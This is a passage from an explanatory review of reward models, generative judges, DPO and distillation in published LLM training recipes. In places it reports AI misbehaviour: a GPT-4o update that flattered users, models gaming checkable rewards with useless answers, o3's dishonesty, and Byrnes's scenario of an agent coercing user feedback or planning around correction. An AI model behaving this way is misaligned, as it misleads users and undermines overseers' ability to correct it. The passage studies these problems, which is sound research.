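Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule for questions about images. They mark each criterion as essential or additional. An answer gets a reward of zero if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Additional criteria can raise the score only if the answer passes this test.

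They also use programs for as much of the judging as possible. If a criterion asks for a particular time of day, for example, a language model copies the time out of the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct time, so it can't copy that instead. It isn't given the image either, because it might then credit an answer with something visible in the picture but missing from the text. Criteria that require understanding language still go to a judge, also without the image. In the team's audits, using program checks and hiding this information reduced the credit given to wrong answers.

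The method raised the average score across 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over ordinary RLVR on the same three training datasets. Many of those benchmarks test mathematics, counting and document reading, where answers are usually right or wrong, so the gain is weak evidence that the method improves open-ended advice of the kind that went wrong in medicine.

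## Which published training recipes dropped the learned reward model, and which kept one?

Nearly every published recipe for a general assistant still uses a learned evaluator. In the newest recipes, programs score tasks with checkable outcomes, and generative judges score most of the rest.

When a recipe uses its evaluator matters as much as what kind of evaluator it is. If the evaluator scores the policy's newest answers during reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to exploit its flaws. If it only labels or filters data before training, the policy can still pick up its biases but can't search for answers that exploit them.

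### Where the evaluator sits

The early recipes built on DPO used a learned evaluator only to prepare the data. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4's ratings to form preference pairs. *Tulu 3* did the same with GPT-4o, and its later RLVR stage rewarded only answers that passed a check. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), Meta used an explicit reward model to choose answers for Llama 3 to imitate, then ran DPO on human comparisons.

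Most recipes from 2025 and 2026 use both a learned evaluator and rule-based checks in the training loop. Examples from 2025 include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* and the Allen Institute's *Olmo 3*. Those from 2026 include StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash*, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* and *GLM-5*, from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller NVIDIA model that went through a long series of reinforcement learning stages, several of them with learned judges.

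R1-Zero remains the clearest case of training without any learned evaluator, but it was a demonstration. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more practical candidate, Lightning, which NVIDIA trained with only supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. NVIDIA trained the larger model, Super, partly with a generative reward model.

| Model | Year | Learned evaluator | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
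| Zephyr | 2023 | GPT-4, rating answers | Data only | Tunstall and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Explicit reward model, choosing answers to imitate | Data only | Grattafiori and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | GPT-4o, rating answers | Data only | *Tulu 3* |
| R1-Zero | 2025 | None | None | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| R1 | 2025 | Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness | In the loop | *DeepSeek-R1* |
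| Qwen3 | 2025 | Reward model trained on human preferences, and a model-based verifier | In the loop | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | The policy itself, with rubrics | In the loop | *Kimi K2* |
| OLMo 3 Think | 2025 | Language model judging chat answers | In the loop | *Olmo 3* |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | Outcome and generative reward models | In the loop | *GLM-5* |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 2026 | Generative reward model, model-based verifier, rubric judge | In the loop | *Step 3.5 Flash* |
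| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | Generative reward model | In the loop | *Nemotron 3 Super* |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 2026 | Generative reward model, and judges for long documents and code repair | In the loop | Yang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | The policy itself, with rubrics | In the loop, for specialist teachers | DeepSeek |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 2026 | Generative reward model, and a model-based verifier | In the loop, for the model and its teachers | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
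| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2026 | None named | None disclosed | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |

A training stage named for verifiable rewards can also use a learned reward model. The first reinforcement learning stage of Nemotron 3 Super is called "RL from Verifiable Rewards" and covers 21 environments (sets of tasks, each with its own scoring), including chat and safety. *Nemotron 3 Super* states that NVIDIA used its generative reward model throughout this stage. In Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA ran RLVR and RLHF together and sent each answer to the matching verifier or reward model, yet its report calls the result the "text-RLVR checkpoint". Lightning's RLVR stage may therefore contain a learned judge too.

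### Who chose the winning answers for DPO?

Developers have found several ways to choose the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, without asking people to compare answers. They used about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four answers to each prompt, written by several models and scored by GPT-4. They took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

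Zephyr 7B scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, so the test may favor a model that has learned GPT-4's preferences.

The Allen Institute used much the same procedure for Tülu 3, with GPT-4o rating answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. It also trained an explicit reward model, but used it only to initialize PPO's value function in the RLVR stage. When it tried using the reward model's scores in that stage, results were worse than with the verifiable reward alone.

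Meta paid people to compare answers for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. It repeated four steps in six rounds:

1. Annotators compared pairs of answers from recent versions of the model.
2. The comparisons trained an explicit reward model.
3. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, usually between 10 and 30. The reward model picked the best one, and supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate these picks.
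4. DPO trained the model on human comparisons, mostly from the newest batches.

The third step is best-of-$n$ sampling, one of the two methods that Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimization. If the model learned to reproduce the best of 30 answers perfectly, its KL divergence from the version that generated them would be at most $\log 30 - 29/30$, or about 2.4. Each round therefore moves the model only a short way toward answers the reward model scores highly, and the next round uses new human comparisons.

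Grattafiori and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning methods such as PPO. They report that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. They added the usual remedy for likelihood displacement to the DPO loss.

For the DPO stage of OLMo 3 Think, the Allen Institute mostly did not use a judge to compare answers. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answers, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. Nobody checked which answer in a pair was better, because a model 50 times larger nearly always writes the better one. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. OLMo 3 could apparently no longer learn much by copying Qwen's answers, but could still learn from the difference between good and bad ones.

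This method labels answers without an evaluator, but learned reward models still influence the labels indirectly. Alibaba had trained its Qwen3 models partly with learned reward models, so the stronger model's answers reflect those models' scores. The reinforcement learning stage that followed in OLMo 3 Think used a language model to judge chat answers and programs to check mathematics, code and whether answers followed precise instructions.

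### How the 2026 recipes combine rules and learned judges

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and went through separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, for agent tasks such as software repair, and for general requests. In the reasoning stage, every answer earned a reward of 1 or 0, but some of those verdicts came from judge models. In the general stage, Zhipu AI wanted answers to be correct, to show emotional intelligence and to meet the standards of tasks such as translation or role-playing. It combined three kinds of reward:

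- Rules are precise and easy to interpret, but they cover only what a developer can write as a rule.
- Outcome reward models give consistent scores and make training efficient. The policy can game them more easily by picking up superficial patterns.
- Generative reward models are harder to game, but their scores vary more.

Variation in a judge's scores matters because GRPO compares answers within a small group. If a judge gives the same answer 6 on one reading and 8 on another, part of each advantage is noise, and training needs more answers to average it out. This gives developers a reason to keep a scalar scorer even if they trust it less. *GLM-5* presents these strengths and weaknesses as practical experience and includes no experiment comparing the three.

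At this stage, Zhipu AI also added answers written by human experts. Its researchers had noticed that a model optimized only on model-written text drifts toward wordy, formulaic prose. A language model judge may not penalize that style, so the human examples provide a standard that the rewards might not capture.

StepFun's judge, a generative reward model, resembles the original reward model more than its form suggests. StepFun trained Step 3.5 Flash, a model with 196 billion parameters, using rules to check logic, code and precise instructions, and a model-based verifier for science and mathematics. In a test of 450 training steps on an internal model, that verifier beat a rule-based one by an average of 2.0%. For requests without a checkable answer, the generative reward model generates reasoning about the policy's answer and a fixed reference answer, then outputs its confidence that the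 policy's answer is better.

A formula based on the Bradley–Terry model converts this confidence into a probability of winning, which becomes the reward. On the score scale used earlier, a lead of 1 over the reference answer would give a reward of 0.73. StepFun subtracts a length penalty from the confidence before this conversion, so a penalty of 0.5 would lower that reward to 0.62. Answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or a mixture of languages receive no reward.

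StepFun trained its judge, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning on preference pairs. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, the loss resembles that of a scalar reward model, so it is nearly the same formula that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT.

Raychev and colleagues suspected that rewarding a judge only for its verdict teaches it unreliable reasoning, since it can pick the right answer for a bad reason. StepFun added a second learned evaluator, MetaRM, which lowers the judge's reward when the reasoning behind a correct verdict is flawed. Over 200 training steps on an internal model, this raised scores by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. The gain is modest and the test was short, but the result supports the suspicion.

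NVIDIA's judge for Nemotron 3 Super started from the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge for Nemotron 3 Nano and is about twice the size of the policy it scores. Its training data again came mainly from HelpSteer3 and LMArena, with some newer human preferences. Unlike the Nano judge, it also learned to follow written principles, which let NVIDIA steer the policy on topics such as safety and how the policy describes itself.

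After the 21-environment stage and a stage on software repair, NVIDIA ran a final stage of RLHF alone to improve how the model interacts with users. It also released the judge publicly, which few developers do. This lets outsiders test the judge separately from the policy, as Leike and colleagues had hoped in 2018.

Whether a training stage needs a reward model can depend on the stages that follow it. Yang and colleagues began with instructions that a program can check, such as a limit of 200 words, and used no reward model at that stage. They found that this training can make a model worse at producing responses people prefer, as Yoon and colleagues found in their controlled runs. Yang and colleagues accepted the damage because a later RLHF stage with a learned reward model repaired it, and because a generative reward model would have made the first stage more expensive.

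The same recipe varies the KL penalty with the reward. Yang and colleagues set it to zero for checkable instructions, for a mixed stage of science questions, tool use and structured output, and for long-document tasks. For RLHF they restored it, with a weight of 0.03, to protect the model's other abilities. They also had the judge compare every pair of answers to a prompt, whereas for Nemotron 3 Nano the judge compared only neighbors in a circle.

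Yang and colleagues used a learned judge even in training on software repair. In one stage, most training examples lacked the working copy of the software and its dependencies needed to run a project's tests, so they had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, assess the repairs. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with one set of tools and from 49.8% to 50.8% with another. A later stage ran real tests. Whether code has a verifiable reward therefore depends on the available software as well as on the task.

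A learned evaluator can also be used after training. NVIDIA has several copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super attempt the same difficult agent task, then uses the model itself to compare the attempts and choose one. The model grades each pair of attempts on three criteria, in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry formula turns the grades into preferences. With five attempts per task, success on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 62.7% to 71.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts, the gain was only 1.1 points. Cobbe and colleagues used their learned verifier similarly in 2021.

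### Distillation from specialist teachers

Training one model on many rewards, one after another, tends to undo earlier gains. Yang and colleagues saw some kinds of RLVR shorten the model's reasoning and make it worse at mathematics, while RLHF could make it worse at following instructions. Several developers now use rewards to train separate specialist models, then train the final model to match them, a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

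The procedure in Nemotron 3.5 Super is typical:

1. Developers copy a shared checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and train each copy on one kind of task, with its own rewards. These copies become the teachers.
2. The student, which starts from the same checkpoint, writes an answer to a prompt from one teacher's specialty.
3. That teacher writes nothing. It only computes the probability it would have given to each token of the student's answer.
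4. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does, and lowers the others.

The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_S$ is the student and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 20%, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it only 1%, the advantage is −2.30. On average over the student's own answers, these updates reduce the KL divergence between the student and the teacher.

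Here the student learns from its own text, whereas in ordinary imitation it learns from the teacher's. The teacher therefore corrects mistakes the student actually makes. The student also gets a separate signal for every token, which GRPO with an outcome reward does not provide. *GLM-5* uses the same formula in its final stage and needs only one answer per prompt, because the teacher's probabilities replace the group average.

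At the first step, the student is still the shared checkpoint, $\pi_{\text{start}}$, so the advantages of all the tokens in an answer add up to $\log \pi_T(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$. This is the log-ratio in DPO's implicit reward, without the factor $\beta$. The teacher therefore scores the student's answers by how much more likely its training has made them.

Developers distill from different kinds of teachers. DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialist models into DeepSeek-V4, replacing the previous version's mixed reinforcement learning stage. The distillation compares the full probability distributions of teacher and student at each position, because an estimate from only the token the student wrote is noisy and can make training unstable. GLM-5 used the final checkpoints of earlier training stages as teachers, to recover skills that later stages had weakened. Yang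 and colleagues used three teachers. One had been through RLHF and another through the two stages on instructions and mixed tasks. The mathematics teacher was the model after supervised fine-tuning, which had learned mathematics well from imitation alone.

StepFun merged its specialists in areas such as mathematics, code and human preference by ordinary imitation, a step that DeepSeek's R1 also used. The specialists wrote answers, StepFun filtered out bad ones, and a single model learned from the rest. StepFun then trained that model with further reinforcement learning, using both checks and the generative judge.

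In Nemotron 3.5, the teachers differ in how much they depend on learned evaluators. Only programs scored the video teacher's multiple-choice answers and object tracking. The reasoning teacher trained on a mix that was 90% science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash verified its science and mathematics answers, and tests checked its code. The alignment teacher, which specializes in conversation, trained mainly by RLHF on human preference data, some of it newly collected. A judge compared each of its answers with one from Google's Gemma 4 31B and scored them against a rubric.

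*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also gives the mixture of prompts, so we can estimate the alignment teacher's share of the final training. The first stage of distillation ran for 30 steps of 512 prompts, and 20% of them went to this teacher. The second ran for 40 steps of 1,024 prompts, and 30% went to it. In total, the teacher received about 15,400 of 56,300 prompts, or 27%. No reward model scored answers during this final training, but one had been used earlier to train the alignment teacher.

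NVIDIA weakened the signal in the second stage to keep training stable, replacing the teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. In the example above, the mixture reduces the advantage from +0.69 to +0.18 for the token that is more probable under the teacher than under the student, and moves it from −2.30 to −0.20 for the token that is less probable. No token can then have an advantage below −0.22, even if the teacher gives it a probability near zero.

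It is hard to tell from the published results how much the alignment teacher helped. On NVIDIA's internal chat test, judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of its comparisons, against 34.3% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an older and much larger model. In a public test based on people's votes, the two models' preliminary ratings were almost level after an adjustment for style (1,420 and 1,426). Super was behind without any adjustment and ahead with an adjustment for factual accuracy. The models also differ in many other ways.

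Claims about the efficiency of distillation need care. Yang and colleagues compared distillation with RLHF from the same starting point on ArenaHard 2.0, a test of open-ended requests:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation reached similar or better scores in a third of the steps, but one of its teachers had already been through RLHF from the same starting checkpoint, and the 52 steps don't include that training. The comparison therefore shows that copying a trained specialist is fast, not that a developer could have skipped RLHF. That speed is useful if the specialist already exists or has several students. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* similarly reports that distillation beat reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter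 model with about a tenth of the GPU time, a figure that also excludes the teacher's training.

Yang and colleagues kept the reward model and added distillation as an extra stage. After distillation, they ran a further 30 steps of RLHF, mainly to improve creative writing and open-ended problem-solving.

### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their main models, though each has described some use of learned or human feedback.

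In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains models with several reward signals and that their relative weights shape the result. It published this account after a GPT-4o update, released on April 25, 2025, flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

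OpenAI did not describe how it turned the ratings into a reward. Users can't rate the answers that a model writes during training, so a learned model presumably predicted their ratings. The failure may then have been overoptimization of those predictions, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. But the predictions could also have been accurate, and the fault could lie in what people reward with a thumbs-up. The copied summaries of 2019, where labelers rewarded what was easy to check, are ambiguous in the same way.

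The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the favorable numbers. A combination of learned and human signals can therefore fail much as a single reward model can, and the weights between the signals can also be set badly.

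OpenAI also disclosed a learned judge for its o-series reasoning models. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that scores answers to safety-related prompts using OpenAI's written safety policies. The researchers first used this judge to filter the examples that the model in training would imitate, then to supply a reward during reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they hid the model's reasoning from the judge because they did not want to train the model to write reasoning that earned higher scores.

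Anthropic names its methods but gives few details. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for selected character traits. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic doesn't specify whether these rankings train a reward model, as in the original *Constitutional AI*, or supply pairs for DPO.

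Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and with generative rewards from models. Its report on Gemma 3, an open model from the same year, is more specific. Google trained Gemma 3 using known answers to mathematics problems, the results of running code, and reward models fitted to human feedback. It averaged the weights of several reward models to make the combined model harder to exploit. Gemma models are much smaller than Gemini, so Google may train Gemini differently.

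These documents show that all three companies used learned evaluators in training in 2024 or later. They don't show how much of the reward came from those evaluators, whether the evaluators were scalar or generative models, or what changed in later versions.

The open recipes have gaps too, because many developers start from models or data that another company's evaluators have already influenced. Removing the reward model from the last step doesn't remove that earlier influence. Huawei Cloud's *AgentOmnia* (2026), for example, describes reinforcement learning with rewards from rules and rubrics, but training started from a finished Qwen3 reasoning model. Yang and colleagues trained their model on millions of mathematics solutions written by versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and by GPT-OSS-120B.

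Published recipes are not a representative sample of how companies train models. Most come from a few Chinese companies, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute, which release model weights and have reasons to explain their methods. These developers often borrow from one another, so similar recipes are not independent tests of the same idea. Reports also describe what worked in the final run and rarely compare it with the same run without a learned evaluator. The table therefore shows which components developers kept, but not how much worse their models would have been without them.

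## Are the newer methods still a form of reward modeling?

Some of the newer methods are still reward modeling. A judge trained on human preferences is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, and DPO fits the same model of human choices that reward models use, but inside the policy. RLVR is not reward modeling, because people write its rewards by hand, whereas Christiano, Leike and their colleagues proposed reward modeling for goals that nobody could write that way. A judge that applies a rubric combines the two, because the standard is written down but a learned model determines whether a response meets it.

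### Is a language model secretly a reward model?

According to Rafailov and colleagues, a policy trained with DPO represents both the language model and the reward, because its log-ratio to the reference policy gives every answer a score. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, went further in *Why reward models are key for alignment* (2024). He called the policy the secondary product of DPO training because DPO's loss comes directly from the loss for a reward model.

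The log-ratio alone doesn't show that a method is reward modeling, because every fine-tuned model has one. Any policy that gives every answer some probability is the best policy under the KL penalty for the reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, however it was trained. If a developer fine-tunes a model on legal contracts, this formula gives high scores to text that reads like a contract, although nobody has compared two answers. A model trained by RLVR also has an implicit reward. DPO has a better claim to be reward modeling because it fits this score to human comparisons.

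DPO and RLHF are equivalent in that they have the same best possible policy, so they share any faults in that target. Hu and colleagues use two standards for how the policy should behave as the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinks toward zero. The stricter standard requires the policy to approach an ideal one that can keep the variety in people's preferences, while the weaker standard allows it to end up always giving the single most preferred answer.

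DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, which concentrates on a single answer when $\beta$ is small. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and the reference policy gives the two equal probability. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal policy chooses A 73% of the time, which happens to match people's choices. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it chooses A 88% of the time, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 more than 99.99% of the time. This hardly matters for arithmetic, but it does for stories and jokes, where many different answers can be good. Switching from RLHF to DPO doesn't help, because the problem comes from the objective they share.

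The equivalence is much less informative about training on a finite dataset, where the two methods can learn different scores from the same comparisons. In the experiments described earlier, explicit reward models usually predicted people's choices on new material better than implicit rewards did.

Using a DPO policy as a reward model is also awkward, as Lambert points out, because it requires the reference model. Suppose the policy gives answer A a log-probability of −50 and the reference model gives it −52, so the log-ratio is +2. For answer B, the log-probabilities are −40 and −39, so the log-ratio is −1. The implicit reward is therefore higher for A. Someone with only the policy would see that B has a much higher log-probability and would probably rank the answers in the wrong order. If a developer releases a DPO model without its reference model, other people can't readily use it as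 a reward model.

### Judges that do a reward model's job

A generative judge can play the same role in training as the single-number scorer in InstructGPT, though the two look very different. NVIDIA's judges learned from human preferences and score answers that no person has read, and the policy trains to raise those scores. They are reward models if the term is defined by that role.

The written reasoning also lets researchers check whether a judge prefers an answer for the reasons a person would give. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested 19 language models this way. They took 250 examples from each of four areas of HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts had compared two answers and explained their choice. They had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and kept the examples with three to seven points. Each model then chose an answer and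 listed its main reasons, and another model counted how many of the expert's points appeared in the list. Each reason could match only one point, so a vague reason couldn't earn credit for several.

In one example, a user had asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred the second answer and gave four reasons, including that the first answer left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer too. The larger model, o3, gave three of the expert's reasons, while o3-mini gave none. It praised the second answer's emoji and its heading, which promised ads of under 100 characters, but didn't count the characters.

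Across the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the experts' reasons. Even the best models matched only about 40%. This is less bad than it sounds, because two people who prefer the same answer may give different reasons. Also, if the models could list only five reasons, as in the setting Wang and colleagues describe, they could match at most 71% of a seven-point explanation. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the 40%, since both models faced the same limits.

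Wang and colleagues then trained a judge on reasons as well as verdicts. It earned nothing for a wrong verdict. For a right one, its reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k \in M} P_k$$

where $H$ is the number of points the expert made, $M$ is the set of positions in the judge's list that hold a matching reason, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the expert made four points and the judge lists three reasons. If its first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If its second and third match, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3)/4, or 0.29. The judge therefore does better by putting the reasons that experts share at the top.

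This training raised the match between the judge's reasons and human reasons from 25% to 37%, but the match fell when the judge trained on verdicts alone. The new judge beat judges trained only on verdicts by 3% and 7% on two benchmarks, and a policy trained with it improved by 7% on creative writing. These results and StepFun's results from penalizing flawed reasoning suggest that a judge's reasons affect how well it works as a reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers will need human annotation for the foreseeable future.

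### When the judge has a rubric and few labels

Many judge models now use hardly any human labels collected for the purpose. Rafailov and colleagues noted in 2023 that in some methods people provide only weak supervision, through a text rubric that guides a model's labels. Such a judge still scores new answers, so it serves part of a reward model's function. But reward modeling was also a way to learn standards that people could apply without being able to state them, and a rubric covers only what a person or model can put into words.

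In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, a clinician comparing two answers could have preferred the one whose urgent advice was easier to find, without writing a criterion about clarity. With a rubric, someone has to notice that the criterion is missing and add it.

The judge's standards don't all come from the rubric, though. In those experiments, the judges that had no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. They had apparently learned something about good advice that the rubric didn't mention, presumably from human writing and whatever feedback their developers had used. Their ratings therefore still depend on human judgment, but nobody collected that judgment for this task, and it can't be traced to particular people.

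If the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) is right, even a reward model trained on many comparisons gets some of its values from the text its underlying language model learned from earlier. In this respect, a rubric judge therefore differs from an ordinary reward model by degree. The clearest difference is in how developers correct a mistake. They collect more judgments and retrain a reward model, whereas with a rubric they usually rewrite the criteria.

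### The return of the handwritten reward

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that learned rewards were the weak part of RLHF. He imagined using it to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. People would compare pairs of board positions and choose the one they preferred. A reward model trained on perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons could imitate this "vibe check", and the program would learn to reach positions the model scored highly.

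Karpathy expected that training a Go program to reach positions people liked would fail, because people's impression of a position is only a rough guide to who will win and because overoptimization would soon set in. He thought RLHF had the same problems in language models, and that this was why developers had to stop it after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo could train for much longer because its reward was winning the game.

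Karpathy still considered RLHF useful, mainly because judging answers is easier than writing them, which the original programme had also assumed. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick the best of several. He also saw no easy replacement. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarizing an article, answering an ambiguous question about installing software, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python.

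The last of these now looks the easiest to reward, because a program can run the translated code on tests. The joke is about as hard to reward as it was in 2024. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) described RLVR as the new major stage of training, added to supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. He credited it with most of the year's progress in capability and wrote that it had absorbed computing power meant for pretraining. He also called its rewards "non-gameable", which is too strong, because models have since met formal specifications without solving the problem and satisfied checkable instructions with useless answers.

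Defenders of reward modeling can reply that RLVR covers tasks reward modeling never needed to cover. If a sum has a known answer, nobody has to learn from human judgments whether an answer of 12 is correct. The RLHF Book's 2026 lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* still justifies RLHF by goals that are easy to judge but hard to write down, and tasks with a checkable answer mostly don't fit that description.

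According to the RLHF Book, researchers often applied early RLHF to control problems and other traditional reinforcement learning tasks to find out whether preferences alone could guide a system through hard problems. Most of the 2017 experiments used games and robots that already had a reward function. The researchers hid that score from the system and used it to measure how well the method worked, so the experiments don't show that they wanted to replace the score in a game like Pong. Mathematics is a better example of one kind of reward replacing another. *DeepSeekMath* trained a policy with a learned reward model in 2024, and R1-Zero used rules for the same kind of problem a year later.

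So the reply is mostly right, but if checkable reasoning was never within the programme's scope, the programme can't be credited with the progress that Karpathy attributes to RLVR. Even when an answer can be checked, the rest of the response still needs human judgment. R1-Zero reached correct answers through text that people found hard to read, and DeepSeek brought people back to fix it.

### Rewards from consequences

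In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to move further from human ratings. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing what it leads to. A system trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the effects of an action. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could learn from exam results.

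A grounded reward can still come from a person. If a user bakes a cake from a recipe and reports whether it tastes good, the rating is grounded because it measures a consequence of the recipe, whereas an expert's rating based only on reading the recipe is prejudgement.

This objection applies better to RLHF for chatbots than to the original programme. InstructGPT's labelers rated advice that nobody had followed. In the 2017 backflip experiment, people watched what the robot had done. Leike and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the idea that people can judge outcomes. Much early reward modeling was therefore grounded, as Silver and Sutton define the term.

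Their proposal also brings a reward model back. They accept that pursuing one fixed signal, such as the number of steps taken, doesn't seem enough for a general assistant that users can steer. They suggest a neural network that takes in the system's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single reward. The user's feedback, such as how satisfied they are, then adjusts this network during training. In a simple version, the network sets a weight $w_j$ for each measured signal $s_j$:

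$$\max_{w}\; F(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_j w_j\, s_j\Big]$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the policy that does best on the weighted signals, and $F$ is the user's satisfaction with that policy. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization. If the fitness assistant pushes its user to exhaustion by maximizing step counts, the user complains, the weight on steps falls, and the policy trains on the new mixture.

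This scheme uses a scalar reward model fitted to human feedback and updated as the policy changes, much as in 2017. The main addition is access to measurements of the world, which lets a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of training. Rewards are also judged by the behavior they produce, whereas a reward model in a standard RLHF pipeline only has to predict people's choices between existing answers.

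Steven Byrnes, who researches alignment for reinforcement learning agents, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but thinks this plan for controlling them would fail. A system rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If user feedback is part of the reward, a capable enough system could pressure or force the user to give good feedback.

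Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights doesn't solve this. Suppose the network can choose among rewards built from 100 different signals. If a powerful system would behave dangerously under all of them, even a clever method for choosing among them won't help. He admits that he may have misread the brief proposal, and he supports his premise with examples rather than a proof. But Silver and Sutton's argument requires a reward in their space that would be safe for a very capable system to maximize, and they don't identify one.

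The disagreement is about whether people can keep correcting the system. Today, developers train a system, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. Silver and Sutton's scheme would build this loop into training through user feedback. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working for systems like o3, and thought OpenAI could fix that model's dishonesty without any new ideas. He expects it to fail once a system can foresee the correction and plan around it. His objection is therefore to future agents that rely far more on reinforcement learning, and it applies equally to grounded rewards and those learned from human approval.

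### An objective that people can examine

Lambert's essay makes a different case for keeping reward models, based on what people can learn from them. A reward model takes any text and returns one number, whereas a chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the prompt and on a long series of sampled words. For example, researchers can write two answers that differ only in the political view they express and see which scores higher. Lambert complained that developers treated reward models as a by-product of training and rarely published them.

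Lambert gave a small demonstration with a public reward model, scoring a message as it grew word by word. "I love to walk" scored −0.385, and adding "the dog" raised the score to 2.305. A later version that broke off in the middle of a question scored 2.377, while the finished question scored 1.298. He couldn't explain the pattern. Some of it may mean little, since reward models usually train on finished answers, but developers were using reward models like this one to train their models.

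Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) inspected reward models far more thoroughly in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They studied ten open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. They used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 answers for each model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one based on Gemma.

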